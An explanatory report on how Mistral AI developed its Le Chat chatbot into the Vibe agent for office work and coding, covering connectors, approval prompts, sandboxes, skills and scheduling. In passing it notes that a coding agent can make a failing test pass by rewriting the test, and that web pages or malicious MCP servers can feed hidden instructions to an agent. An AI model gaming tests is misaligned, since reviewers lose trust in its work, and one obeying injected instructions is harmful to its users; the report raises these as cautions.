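# How Mistral AI turned its Le Chat chatbot into Vibe, an agent for work and code

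## Mistral and Le Chat before the change, 2023 to 2025

On 28 May 2026 the French company Mistral AI renamed its chatbot from Le Chat to Vibe, announcing the change at its first summit, in Paris. Mistral presents Vibe as a single AI agent for office work and software development. According to the company's *Vibe gets to work* (2026), existing users kept their conversations, settings and plans. Le Chat was then a little over two years old and already had many of Vibe's office functions.

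### The company

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They had met as students at the École polytechnique. Mensch, now chief executive, had since worked at Google DeepMind. Lample, the chief science officer, and Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta.

Mistral makes large language models, which are programs that have learned patterns from a very large body of text. Given some text, a model produces a likely continuation piece by piece. With further training on instructions and conversations, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write software.

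From the start, Mistral published some of its models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, within the licence's terms. In its founding statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the company argued that open models give customers control over cost, keep their data private and let them set their own editorial tone. Its first model, Mistral 7B, had about seven billion parameters and was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

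In the same statement, Mistral said it planned to make money by selling proprietary models that customers could install on their own servers or in a private cloud, and services that it would host for them. VentureBeat (2026) reported from the summit that Mistral's first customer was the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023, when Mistral had 15 employees. A representative of the bank said at the summit that agents built on Mistral's models help with the identity checks banks must make on their clients, and that the share of incomplete files had fallen from 80% to 10%. The testimonial was given at Mistral's own event, so it is better evidence of what Mistral sells than of how well the agents work.

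Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, Mistral had more than 100 large corporate customers in early 2026, including TotalEnergies, HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML, and partnerships with governments including those of France, Germany and Luxembourg. About 60% of revenue came from Europe. In September 2026 Mistral raised a further €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* put the number of large corporate customers at over 125.

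OpenAI and Anthropic, the US companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, earn a good part of their income from subscriptions and have far larger consumer audiences than Mistral. According to VentureBeat, Mistral has relied almost entirely on companies and governments. A free chatbot helped such a business mainly by showing what its models could do, so it makes sense that most of the features later added to Le Chat were ones an employer might pay for.

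### Chatbots, agents and tools

A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether a delivery can move to Thursday. The user copies the message into the chat and asks for a polite yes. The model writes a reply, and the user copies it back into the mail program, checks the address and sends it.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, choosing and using software tools. For example, a user can type a single request to find a supplier's email about a delivery and reply that Thursday is fine. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so it outputs a tool call, which is a short structured request containing the name of a function, such as "search mail", and the values to fill in, such as the supplier's name. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model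 is working from. The model then produces a draft and a second tool call to send it.

In May 2025, Mistral described agents as autonomous systems that plan and take actions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this definition in *Build AI agents with the Mistral Agents API* and translates it as "a system prompt plus a bundle of tools running in a loop". (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.) Because the tools run in a loop, each result can change the next step. If the search finds three emails from the supplier, the model can open them all and pick out the one about the delivery. If it finds none, the model can ask the user for another name.

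Mistral AI's help page *Using my MCP Connectors with le Chat* separates tool calls that only fetch information ("read events"), such as finding a person's last three emails, from those that change something ("write events"), such as sending a summary to a team. Before either kind runs, Le Chat by default shows the user the function it will call and the values it will pass, and the user can approve the call once, approve it permanently or decline. A mistake in a write event can be harder to fix than a bad chatbot draft, because an email sent by an agent may already have reached its recipient.

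Le Chat links to a mailbox through a connector. Mistral AI's *What are Connectors?* describes connectors as two-way bridges to outside services that let Le Chat draft an email, schedule a meeting or find a document in cloud storage. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to language models. The owner of a service can set up one MCP server that lists and runs its functions, and any assistant that supports MCP can use it, so the maker of each assistant doesn't have to write separate code for each service.

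Vibe also relies on three things that matter less for a single email:

- A skill is a stored set of written instructions for a recurring kind of task. A purchasing department might write down how it answers suppliers, whom it copies in and which dates it never accepts, and the agent would load that text whenever such a request came up.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment. An agent that runs code can delete or damage files, and in a sandbox the damage stays inside.
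- A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, which a person can review before it joins the main version.

### 2024: from demonstration to work assistant

Le Chat opened on 26 February 2024 as a free beta with a waiting list (Malay Mail, 2024). On the same day, Mistral released a new model, Mistral Large, and Microsoft announced a partnership with the company. Fortune's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024) presented the partnership as a way for Microsoft to depend less on OpenAI. Mistral AI's *Le Chat* (2024) introduced the chatbot as "a first demonstration of what you can build with Mistral models".

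Users could choose between three models: Large, Small and a prototype called Next, which Mistral had designed to give brief answers. Le Chat could answer questions, summarise or translate an article and draft a presentation. It had no access to the internet, and Mistral warned that its answers might be out of date. In the supplier example, it could only have drafted the reply.

Even so, Mistral was targeting businesses from launch. The announcement offered them a "le Chat Enterprise" that they could run on their own systems, with moderation they could adjust. Mistral gave few details beyond an invitation to get in touch, and the product it launched under the same name 14 months later was much larger.

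In August 2024 Mistral added an early version of a feature it called Agents. Mistral AI's *Build, tweak, repeat* (2024) explains that these Agents combined a model with additional context, instructions and examples, and that users could share them within an organisation. Mistral was still working on connecting them to tools and data sources. They were therefore closer to saved prompts than to the looping, tool-using systems called agents elsewhere in this report.

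The first big expansion came on 18 November 2024, and it took Le Chat well past conversation. Mistral AI's *Mistral has entered the chat* (2024) lists the additions:

- Web search with citations removed the main limitation of the launch version. Mistral said that a significant share of use came from students and professionals, who needed current information.
- Canvas opened a second panel in which the user and the model could edit the same document, presentation or piece of code, keep versions of it and export the result. Before this, changing one paragraph meant generating the whole answer again.
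- A new model, Pixtral Large, let Le Chat read long PDF files and images, including tables, diagrams and equations.
- An outside company, Black Forest Labs, supplied image generation.

Mistral now called Le Chat a "free generative AI work assistant", and its examples for Agents were office tasks: scanning receipts for expense reports, condensing meeting minutes and processing invoices. The announcement compared Le Chat with ChatGPT, Claude and the search assistant Perplexity on seven features chosen by Mistral, and listed Le Chat as having all of them. Mistral also listed ChatGPT as having all seven, three of them only for paying users, so at that point it could fairly advertise that Le Chat was free more than that it could do anything new.

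### 2025: company data, research and memory

On 6 February 2025 Mistral released Le Chat apps for iOS and Android. The same update added a code interpreter, which let the model write a short Python program, have it run and use the output, for instance to turn an uploaded table into a chart. Previously, it could only estimate the figures or leave the code for the user to run. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral adds major updates to its AI assistant* (2025) also describes Flash Answers, a mode that produced up to 1,000 words per second, and a deal with the news agency Agence France-Presse that gave Le Chat access to newswire stories. Mistral introduced paid plans at the same time, with Pro at $14.99 a month.

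All of this still relied on what the user brought to the chat or what was on the public web. Mistral launched Le Chat Enterprise on 7 May 2025 to give the chatbot access to information inside a company. Mistral AI's *Introducing Le Chat Enterprise* (2025) starts with enterprise search, which let Le Chat look through Google Drive, SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Calendar and Gmail and use what it found in its answers. The user no longer had to fetch the supplier's email. The search followed the access rights already set in those systems, so employees could not use Le Chat to find files they had no right to open.

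The second addition was an agent builder, which let staff build assistants for their routine tasks without writing code. Mistral said these assistants would connect to the customer's applications and document libraries, a feature missing in August 2024. Administrators got an activity log for audits. Customers could run the product on their own machines, in a cloud of their choice or on Mistral's servers, an option Mistral called hybrid deployment. Mistral planned to release the features over the following two weeks and said MCP support would come "soon".

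Two months later, on 17 July 2025, Mistral added several features for individual users. The most substantial was Deep Research, released first as a preview. According to Mistral AI's *Le Chat dives deep* (2025), the system took a broad question, asked for clarification if needed, broke the question into parts, searched for sources and wrote a structured report with references. Mistral described the component behind it as an agent with tools. The system was an agent in the stricter sense, since it planned and then took several steps without a new prompt for each, but it did not change anything in the user's other applications.

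The other July features were simpler. Voice mode let people speak their requests, and Think mode passed harder questions to Magistral, a model that Mistral had trained to reason at length before answering. Users could edit an image by describing the change. Projects grouped related conversations and files in one folder and kept the chosen tools and settings, so someone working on a tender for weeks did not have to upload the same documents each time.

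On 2 September 2025 Le Chat became able to act in many other companies' software. Mistral AI's *Le Chat. Custom MCP connectors. Memories* (2025) announced a directory of more than 20 connectors, most of them for business services such as GitHub for code, Asana and Jira for managing tasks, Outlook, Notion, and Stripe for payments. Users could also connect any other remote server that followed the MCP standard, and administrators controlled who could use each connector. In one of Mistral's examples, Le Chat compares the financial obligations in several legal documents stored in Box, an online file service, and uploads a summary to Box. In another, it summarises open issues from Jira and drafts a page for the team's planning meeting. In both, as in the example of the supplier's email, the assistant reads in one place, writes something and puts it where it belongs.

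Another of the five examples had Le Chat summarise customer reviews held in Databricks, a data platform, although the directory on the same page marked the Databricks connector as "coming soon". Mistral offered the connectors on the free plan, whereas in May it had presented its links to company data as part of a product for large organisations.

Memory arrived on the same day, also as a free beta. Users had previously had to repeat background information in each new conversation or keep it in a project. With Memories, Le Chat saved facts and preferences automatically and used them in later conversations. Mistral had asked users what they wanted from the feature, and one had answered, "I need a hammer, not a friend." Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked about a legal policy weeks after uploading a PDF. Le Chat found the right section without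 a second upload. When it used a memory, Le Chat displayed the fact and linked to the source. Users could edit or delete single entries, export them, start a conversation without memory or turn the feature off.

By the autumn of 2025, eight months before the product changed its name, someone with the right connectors could ask Le Chat to find an email, write a reply and send it. The user still had to make each request, and Mistral's announcements of May, July and September 2025 include no way to schedule a task for, say, every Monday morning. The agent that took over longer work in 2026 grew out of a separate tool, already called Vibe, that Mistral's programmers used from the command line. VentureBeat quotes Lacroix telling the summit audience that, as the team gave the tool harder tasks, "we realized that this really didn't need to be bound to the CLI" (command-line interface).

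## The coding agent first called Vibe, and how a coding session works

Mistral released a command-line coding agent called Mistral Vibe on 9 December 2025. The name echoes "vibe coding", slang for describing a program in everyday words and letting a model write it. The agent runs in a terminal, a window where developers type commands, for example to run tests or save versions of their code. According to Mistral's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025), it could explore a project, change its files and run commands in response to plain-language requests. Until 28 May 2026, "Vibe" referred only to this coding agent.

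### From the terminal to the cloud

The first version ran on Devstral 2, a programming model with 123 billion parameters that Mistral released on the same day with open weights. A smaller version with 24 billion parameters could run on a consumer's computer. Devstral 2 solved 72.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks. Mistral also had annotators from an independent company compare it with two rivals. They preferred Devstral 2 in 42.8% of comparisons with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and preferred DeepSeek in 28.6%. They clearly preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devstral 2, and Mistral acknowledged that a gap with closed models remained.

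Mistral published the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, so developers could read the standing instructions it gives the model. Willison (2025) looked through the code on the first day and, in *mistralai/mistral-vibe*, called it a neat version of "the now standard terminal coding agent pattern". Willison then had the agent build a Space Invaders game and wrote that it "did OK".

Mistral released Vibe 2.0 on 27 January 2026. Teams could now define their own subagents, or helper agents for particular jobs, and developers could start skills with a short command. The agent could also ask multiple-choice questions when a request was unclear. Mistral moved it from free testing into the paid Le Chat plans, so one subscription covered both products four months before they shared a name. Lacroix told VentureBeat at the time that the industry still had to work out how developers could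 hand over several tasks at once and let them run unattended.

In spring 2026, Mistral introduced remote agents, which run on cloud machines that it manages. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) reported that developers could start one from the terminal or from Le Chat, leave it working and run others alongside it. A new general-purpose model, Mistral Medium 3.5, replaced Devstral 2 as the default. On 28 May, Mistral added a web page called Code Mode for these remote sessions, and an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

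### One bug fix, from request to pull request

Suppose a company's ordering program promises delivery in two working days. A customer who orders on a Friday should get a Tuesday date, but the program shows Sunday. The project already has a test for this case, a few lines of code that pass a Friday to the delivery function and check that it returns Tuesday. The test fails. Here is how a developer could fix the bug with the Vibe CLI as it worked in May 2026.

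The developer opens the project's folder in a terminal, starts Vibe and asks it to find out why the Friday delivery test fails and fix the cause. Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* recommends naming the file, the failing test or the expected behaviour to give the agent a place to start. According to the README in Mistral's code repository, Vibe automatically gathers more context by scanning the folder's structure and the state of Git, the software that records each change to the code. It also loads any instruction file the team has left for agents, if the developer has marked the folder as trusted.

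The faulty function is not yet in the model's context, so the model outputs a tool call to search the text for the function's name. Vibe runs the search and returns the matching lines with their file names and line numbers. The model then outputs tool calls to read the test and the file that contains the function. It finds that the function adds two calendar days to the order date and ignores weekends.

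At this point the developer may want to see a plan. The README describes a "plan" profile, in which the agent can search and read without asking for approval but does not change files. Since the May update, the developer can edit the plan before the agent carries it out. Here the plan might be to change the function to skip Saturdays and Sundays, run the Friday test and then run all the others. The developer could add a test for orders placed on a Saturday. The agent can also ask whether public holidays count as working days, offering two to four answers and a box for a different one. Planning saves little time on a fix this small. It helps more with a change across dozens of files, where a misunderstanding can affect many of them before anyone notices.

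To edit the function, the model outputs the lines to be replaced and the new lines. Vibe finds the old lines in the file and swaps them. In May 2026 the default profile asked for approval before changing a file, and heise online's hands-on test, *Mistral Vibe* (2026), confirmed this for both the CLI and the VS Code extension. The developer can allow an action once, always allow it or deny it, as with Le Chat's connectors. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* also lists an option to allow it for the rest of the session.

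Developers can also answer such questions in advance by setting each tool to "always", "ask" or "never". For the tool that runs commands, they can set rules for particular commands. In this project, the developer might let Vibe run the tests without asking, have it ask before most other commands and block `rm -rf`, which can delete a whole folder. Mistral later changed the default so that Vibe edits files without asking but still asks before running most commands. A developer who has first saved a clean version in Git can undo a bad edit, but a command can affect things outside the project.

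Next, the model asks to run the tests. In an example from Context7's *Mistral Vibe*, a summary of the code repository, the model supplies the command `pytest tests/ -v`, and Vibe returns the printed results with a code that indicates success or failure. Suppose the Friday test now passes, but an older test fails because it expects a Sunday delivery. The model reads the result, opens the older test and has to decide whether the test or the function is wrong. The developer should check that decision carefully, since an agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting it.

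Once all the tests pass, the agent saves the changes on a new branch, a separate copy of the code's history. It then opens a pull request on GitHub, where the team keeps its code, and describes the work for the colleague who reviews it. If the team requires two reviewers or an automatic check, those rules apply to the agent's work too.

### Subagents and parallel sessions

The program might also calculate dates outside the delivery function. Finding those places could mean reading fifty files, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For Devstral 2, the limit was 256,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the agent read every file itself, it would use much of that limit on code unrelated to the bug.

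A subagent avoids this. The main agent writes a short assignment, such as listing every function that calculates a delivery date, and passes it to a second agent with its own working text. That agent searches and reads without consulting the user, then returns only its answer. Vibe comes with one subagent, called "explore", which cannot change files. Teams can write others, for example to review pull requests or write tests.

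Before version 2.0, Vibe lacked the subagents Claude Code had, according to *Creating “sub-agents” with Mistral Vibe* (2026), which explains how to get a similar effect by writing a separate set of instructions for, say, a testing specialist. A later fix, listed in NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.10.0*, made subagents share the permissions of the session that started them.

Parallel sessions are for unrelated tasks. While one agent corrects the delivery date, the developer can start a second session to update the program's documentation and a third to add a new payment method. In the cloud, each session has its own copy of the code and normally ends in its own pull request. The developer spends less time waiting, but people still have to review three sets of changes and reconcile any conflicts where two sessions edited the same lines.

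### The cloud sandbox

The developer could also have run the bug fix in the cloud from the start by typing `&` before the request. Vibe then returns a web address where the developer can follow the work. According to Mistral's *Sessions*, Mistral creates a sandbox for the session and the agent copies the GitHub repository into it. The agent then follows the same steps as in the local session, and the developer can close the laptop while it works.

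Each session runs in its own sandbox, a Linux environment with common programming tools. The sandbox cannot reach the developer's computer or other users' sandboxes. According to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, the agent can access the internet, for instance to install a missing package or read documentation, but nobody can connect to the sandbox from outside. Users could not yet restrict which sites the agent contacted. Mistral advises against giving the agent passwords or keys to live systems, which is sensible for any agent that might follow hostile instructions on a web page.

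A cloud session can last up to 24 hours, but it ends sooner if the agent asks a question and gets no reply for three hours. During the session, the developer can paste in a reviewer's comment or the output of a failed check, and the agent continues on the same branch. When the session ends, Mistral deletes the sandbox, leaving only a record of the session and what the agent has sent to GitHub.

Mistral announced more control over these sessions than it had ready. Its launch post of 28 May describes users managing sensitive actions and inspecting changes while the agent writes code. But *Limits and lifecycle* lists approvals for sensitive actions, a full view of changes, and any way to interrupt or cancel a session among the features planned for after the launch. Users therefore had to rely mainly on the sandbox and the review on GitHub to contain mistakes. These protect the main version of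 the code well, but they don't control what data the agent sends over the internet during the session.

### Moving a session with /teleport

A developer who starts the bug fix locally but has to leave before the tests finish can move the session to the cloud with the command `/teleport`. According to Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web*, Vibe summarises the conversation, notes the current branch and starts a sandbox from it, including changes not yet saved in Git. It then prints a web address for the new session. If the branch has work not yet on GitHub, Vibe prompts the developer before uploading it and cancels the move if the developer refuses.

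Mistral promised in its launch post that `/teleport` would move a live session "between your terminal and the cloud", with its history and approvals intact. According to its documentation, however, sessions could move only from the terminal to the cloud, with the return still planned, and the cloud agent started from a summary of the conversation. A summary can lose details, so a developer who had mentioned an hour earlier that public holidays count as working days would be wise to repeat this after the move.

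The command also required a paid account, a project on GitHub and a model served by Mistral. Cloud sessions cut off any single command after 30 seconds, whereas the local default, according to Context7's summary, is 300 seconds. A two-minute test suite would finish on the developer's own machine but exceed the cloud limit, unless the agent ran the tests in smaller groups.

### What runs where

Mistral offered the coding agent in three places in May 2026:

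| Surface | Code it works on | Where it runs commands | Status on 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe CLI | A folder on the user's machine | The user's machine | Available |
| VS Code extension | A project open in the editor | The user's machine | Available |
| Code Mode on the web | A copy of a GitHub repository | Mistral's cloud sandbox | Not yet open to the public, according to heise online |

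The CLI and the extension share a harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and checks permissions. A custom agent that a team defines for the terminal therefore also appears in VS Code, according to Mistral's *Agents*. The extension also attaches open files automatically and lets a developer select the faulty lines of the delivery function and ask about them directly. Mistral says the web version uses the same engine in a managed sandbox.

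When the CLI runs locally, Vibe reads files and runs tests on the user's machine, but with a Mistral-hosted model it sends the request and the relevant code to Mistral's servers, where the model produces each next step. According to Mistral's *Install and setup*, the CLI can also work fully offline with a model on the user's own hardware. In a cloud session, Mistral manages the machines that store the code and run the model and commands.

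### Codex, Claude Code and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor already offered cloud or parallel agents when Mistral introduced its own. They also use the same basic loop as Vibe, so a developer switching from one of them would recognise most of the session described above.

According to InfoQ, Mistral stands out by combining open weights, self-hosting and cloud agents. Its open-source harness also helps set it apart, but less so. Willison noted in December 2025 that Claude Code was closed source, but he also named Kimi CLI, from a Chinese developer, as another open-source agent written in the same programming language as Vibe. Open weights matter more to a company that wants to change the model itself. Lacroix told VentureBeat that large companies often have old code in internal languages that ordinary models were not trained on, and that Mistral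 can adapt its models to such code.

In May 2026, however, customers could not have all of this in one session. A developer running Devstral on their company's own machines had to switch to a model served by Mistral before teleporting the bug fix to the cloud, where the session would run on Medium 3.5. A bank that chose Vibe to keep its code in-house would have to do without the remote agents or let Mistral hold a copy of the code while the agents worked.

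## Work Mode and how Vibe carries out an office task

Mistral announced Work Mode on 29 April 2026, together with the remote coding agents and a new model, Mistral Medium 3.5. The mode was at first part of Le Chat, which kept its name for another month. TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI unveils Medium 3.5 model and Work Mode for Le Chat* (2026) covered the mode and the model on 29 April, and NVIDIA's developer reference page *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026) lists the same day as the model's release date. Of the later reports, heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* also dates Work Mode to April, but The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* incorrectly gives early May.

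At first, only Pro, Team and Enterprise customers could use Work Mode, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*. When heise online tried Vibe on 29 May, users on the Free plan could open Work Mode too.

### Mistral Medium 3.5

An agent doing office work may have to read a scanned contract, weigh two conflicting emails and write a short program to analyse a spreadsheet. Mistral used to have a separate model for each of these jobs: Pixtral for images, Magistral for reasoning and Devstral for code. According to VentureBeat (2026), Lample told the summit audience that Mistral had retired all three as separate products and built their abilities into a single model, Medium 3.5.

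Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and can take in 256,000 tokens at once. It is a dense model, which means it uses all of its parameters for every token it produces. Many competing models have a "mixture of experts" design and use only some of their parameters for each token. The Decoder compares Medium 3.5 with Mistral's Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion per token. Medium 3.5 uses three times as many per token, despite being about a fifth of the size. Its dense design makes it expensive to run for its size, but simpler to operate.

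Mistral published the weights, and heise online reported that customers could run the model on as few as four GPUs. The Decoder wrote that even this was probably out of reach for most users without a well-equipped data centre. The model has a modified MIT licence that allows commercial use except by companies with large revenue, which makes it more restrictive than the Apache 2.0 licence of Mistral 7B. Many of the banks and manufacturers that Mistral sells to are probably large enough to need a separate agreement.

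Developers can set the model's reasoning effort for each request. With the setting "none", the model answers straight away. With "high", it first writes out intermediate reasoning, which takes longer and uses more tokens. In the model card, Mistral recommends "high" for complex requests and agents. Vibe users got a similar choice between "fast" and "think" when Mistral merged Chat into Work in September 2026, according to Mistral's *Vibe*.

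At launch, Mistral gave two main scores for the model's work as an agent:

- **77.6% on SWE-bench Verified.** This test gives a model 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects and runs each project's own tests on the proposed fix. Devstral 2 had scored 72.2%.
- **91.4% on τ³-Telecom.** In this test, a simulated customer contacts a phone company with a problem. The agent has to solve it by talking to the customer and using the company's software, while following the company's rules.

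The telecom test is closer to office work because the agent has to combine conversation with tool calls. Medium 3.5 scored high on it, but The Decoder pointed out that in Mistral's own comparison the model was far behind Claude in banking customer service scenarios. Neither headline score measures how well the model can summarise a week of emails and chat messages. Both scores date from spring 2026, before Mistral released the larger Mistral Large 4.

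### One office task, from request to approval

Suppose a product manager at a coffee machine company returns from a week's holiday, with a new machine due to go on sale in October. The manager has connected Outlook, the chat service Slack and the project tracker Linear to Vibe, and types, "Catch me up on the Q4 launch and draft a one-page update for the sales team." Mistral's *Choose Work or Code* suggests a very similar request as a typical use of Work Mode.

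According to Lacroix, the same agent runs both Work Mode and Code Mode. The task therefore follows the same loop as the bug fix in the previous section.

#### Gathering context

Before the model produces anything, the software assembles the model's input text, which includes the request and a list of available tools. In the sample code on Mistral's model card, each tool on such a list has a short description.

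The model then chooses where to look. The manager's request doesn't mention Slack or Outlook, but the tool descriptions make them likely places to find news of a launch. Users can also name a source. Mistral's *Get started with Work* recommends stating the result, the sources, the audience and any limits on length or format. The manager gave a result, an audience and a length, but left the choice of sources to the model.

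If the request is unclear, the model can present a multiple-choice question, as the coding agent does. A request might be unclear because the company has one project called "Q4 launch" and another called "Q4 planning". Vibe can also prompt the user to connect a missing service during the task.

#### The plan

Vibe starts a task immediately, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals* in June 2026, which says "There is no upfront plan to approve". For longer tasks, it shows the steps in a panel beside the conversation. Mistral's *Run your first Vibe Work task* describes the same behaviour, with Vibe picking its tools without asking. Mistral's launch post, however, said that Vibe "maps out a plan and gets your sign-off before it starts", and heise online and The Decoder repeated this.

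The documentation is the better guide to what users would see because it describes the screens one by one. In the example, the panel might list four steps: search Slack, search Outlook, check Linear and write the update. The model generates the steps, and the software displays them and ticks them off. The manager can stop the agent or send a message such as "skip Slack", which the model will take into account in its next steps. But someone who leaves after typing the request may return to find that the agent has spent several minutes searching the wrong project. To approve a plan first, a user could ask for one in the request and tell the agent to wait.

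#### Tool calls across connectors

The model's first tool call might search Slack for "Q4 launch" over the past seven days. The software sends the search to Slack through the manager's connected account and adds the matching messages to the text the model reads. One message mentions a packaging problem, so the model searches Outlook for the packaging supplier. It finds an email saying the boxes will arrive on 12 October instead of 5 October. A third call, to Linear, returns a launch date of 6 October.

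The software has now retrieved all three results correctly, but it can't detect that they conflict. The model has to infer that the machine can't go on sale before the boxes arrive. It could then search for a newer message, ask the manager or point out the conflict in the draft. A weaker model might copy the date from Linear, producing an update that looks complete but gives the sales team a date the company can't meet.

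The manager can open each tool call to see the values the model supplied and the results. This helps to catch a different mistake, a search that was too narrow. If the engineers refer to the machine only by a code name, a search for "Q4 launch" will miss their messages, and the manager won't be able to tell from the draft that anything is missing.

Work Mode launched with connectors on by default, according to The Decoder. This made a task like this one easier to start, but left users more responsible for knowing where their data went. Some searches can pause for approval, so Mistral recommends that users approve common read-only functions in advance to keep the agent from stopping at every lookup.

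An agent uses far more text than a chatbot because the model reads the request and all earlier results at every step. If the task takes 20 steps and the model reads an average of 30,000 tokens at each one, it reads 600,000 tokens in total. At the launch price for developers, which heise online gives as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, that input would cost 90 cents. Another 10,000 tokens of output would add about 8 cents. Mistral can lower this cost by reusing earlier computations, and Vibe subscribers don't pay it directly. Still, the example helps explain why Lample called such agents "extremely token-hungry" at the summit.

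#### The draft in Canvas

The model now writes the update, and Vibe opens it in Canvas, the editor that Le Chat gained in 2024. The manager can edit it there and see what changed between versions. According to Mistral's *Work with Files and Canvas*, users can also open several documents as tabs in one conversation, such as a table of orders and the report based on it.

If the sales team prefers slides, the model can rewrite the update in Marp, a plain-text format for presentations. The software turns this text into slides and can export them as a PowerPoint file. In May, heise online found that the Free plan did not include Canvas, but Mistral's later documentation lists it for all plans, with usage limits.

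This is the best moment for the manager to check the launch date against the supplier's email. Until now the agent has only read from other services, so a mistake in the draft has not reached anyone else.

#### The approval prompt

The manager corrects the date and asks Vibe to post the update in the sales team's Slack channel. The model outputs a tool call with the channel and the text. Because this call would change something outside Vibe, the software holds it and displays an approval prompt. Mistral lists three choices, similar to those in the coding agent:

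| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Continue | Runs this action once |
| Always allow | Runs it and stops asking about this function for the rest of the session |
| Decline | Cancels the action, after which the agent skips the step or asks what to do |

Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, shows how such a pause works. When the model requests a function that needs approval, Mistral's system marks the call as "pending" and stops the conversation. It runs the function only after it receives the reply "allow". If the reply is "deny", the model continues without the function's result.

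Vibe's own prompt probably works in much the same way. The model has no other route into Slack, so it can't post the message by ignoring an instruction to wait. But the prompt only protects users who read it carefully. If the manager clicks Continue without noticing that the model has chosen a channel shared with customers, the software will post the update there. Users can press a stop button once an action is under way, but Mistral warns that this may be too late.

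### Saving the method as a skill

The manager will need a similar update next week and would rather not explain the format again. Mistral's *Reuse work with Skills* recommends asking the agent to "turn this into a Skill" at the end of a successful task. The model then drafts the instructions, and the user edits and saves them.

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, written in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists in plain text. The folder can also hold templates, examples or data. Mistral follows Agent Skills, an open standard developed by Anthropic, so a company can in principle use the same skill with assistants from different makers.

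Vibe loads a skill in three stages. At the start of a session, the software gives the model only the name and a short description of each active skill, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the request, the software loads the full instructions. The model can then open other files in the skill's folder as needed. Mistral lists 12 built-in skills, and their names and descriptions together take up about 1,200 tokens, less than half a percent of what Medium 3.5 can read at once. A company could add dozens more without much reducing the room left for the task.

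The model uses a skill's description to decide whether to load the rest of the skill. Mistral's *Create your first Skill* contrasts "Helps with meetings" with a description that names the exact situation, such as reviewing transcripts of customer calls to find objections and next steps. The manager's skill might begin "Use when someone asks for a weekly update on a product launch". Users can also choose a skill by typing a slash and its name, or by mentioning it in the request.

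Mistral's sample skill for meeting notes instructs the model to write a summary of no more than 80 words, a list of tasks with the people responsible, and a list of open questions, without inventing missing names or dates. The software does not check that the model has followed these instructions, so Mistral suggests testing a new skill on real notes and comparing the result with the format the user wanted.

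One built-in skill, internal-comms, seems made for the manager's task. It provides templates for status reports, newsletters and other internal messages. But when heise online tested it on 29 May 2026, the day after launch, the skill could not use connectors to fetch information for a document. The manager would have had to supply the news from Slack and Outlook, perhaps by having Vibe collect it first without the skill. This gap was significant because Mistral was promoting Vibe as an agent that could find the material and write the report in one go.

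Other built-in skills prepare users for meetings, extract data from documents or look for weaknesses in an argument. Deep Research, a separate feature of Le Chat in 2025, also became a skill. Users can turn off any built-in skill, but heise found that the skill-creator tool could not modify them.

### Adding documents and other systems

A skill contains a method, but the manager's update also depends on facts. Some of these facts are in documents that rarely change, such as the machine's specifications and the launch budget. The manager can upload these documents to a library, a collection of files that stays available across conversations, unlike a file uploaded to a single conversation.

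According to Mistral's *Add context with Libraries*, users can add up to 100 files at a time, each as large as 100 megabytes. They can create any number of libraries, but Mistral limits how much material it processes each month. When the manager attaches the library to a conversation, the software searches it for relevant passages and the model uses them in its answer. Numbered footnotes link to the original text, so the manager can check that a price in the update matches the specifications.

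A library holds copies, which can go out of date. If a colleague changes the budget in SharePoint, the uploaded file will still contain the old figures. A connector reads from the service itself, so it is better for information that changes from day to day. When a web page is added to a library, Vibe stores only the text and leaves out images, charts and linked pages.

Mistral AI itself maintains the connectors for some common services, including Outlook and Linear. According to Mistral, a later update let one connector hold several accounts, so a user could switch between a personal and a work mailbox.

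Suppose the coffee-machine company keeps its stock levels in a program it wrote itself. Mistral has no connector for it, but the company's developers can build an MCP server that offers functions such as "get stock level" and "reserve stock". According to Mistral's *MCP Connectors*, an administrator (the account owner on the Free and Pro plans) adds the server by entering a name and its web address, and Vibe detects which kind of login it requires. The model can then choose "get stock level" just as it chooses a Slack search.

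An MCP server has to be reachable over an encrypted web connection, and Vibe does not support every MCP feature. Mistral does not check third-party servers. Their developers can change a function at any time, and a malicious server could return hidden instructions to the agent. A company that runs its own MCP server avoids much of this risk but has to maintain the server.

### Running the task every Monday

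Once the skill and the sources are in place, the manager can type "Schedule this to run every Monday at 9am". The model turns the sentence into a proposed schedule, which Vibe displays for confirmation. After that, ordinary software tracks the time and starts the task. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* lists options to run a task once, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly. Each run can use the same skills, libraries and connectors as a request typed by hand.

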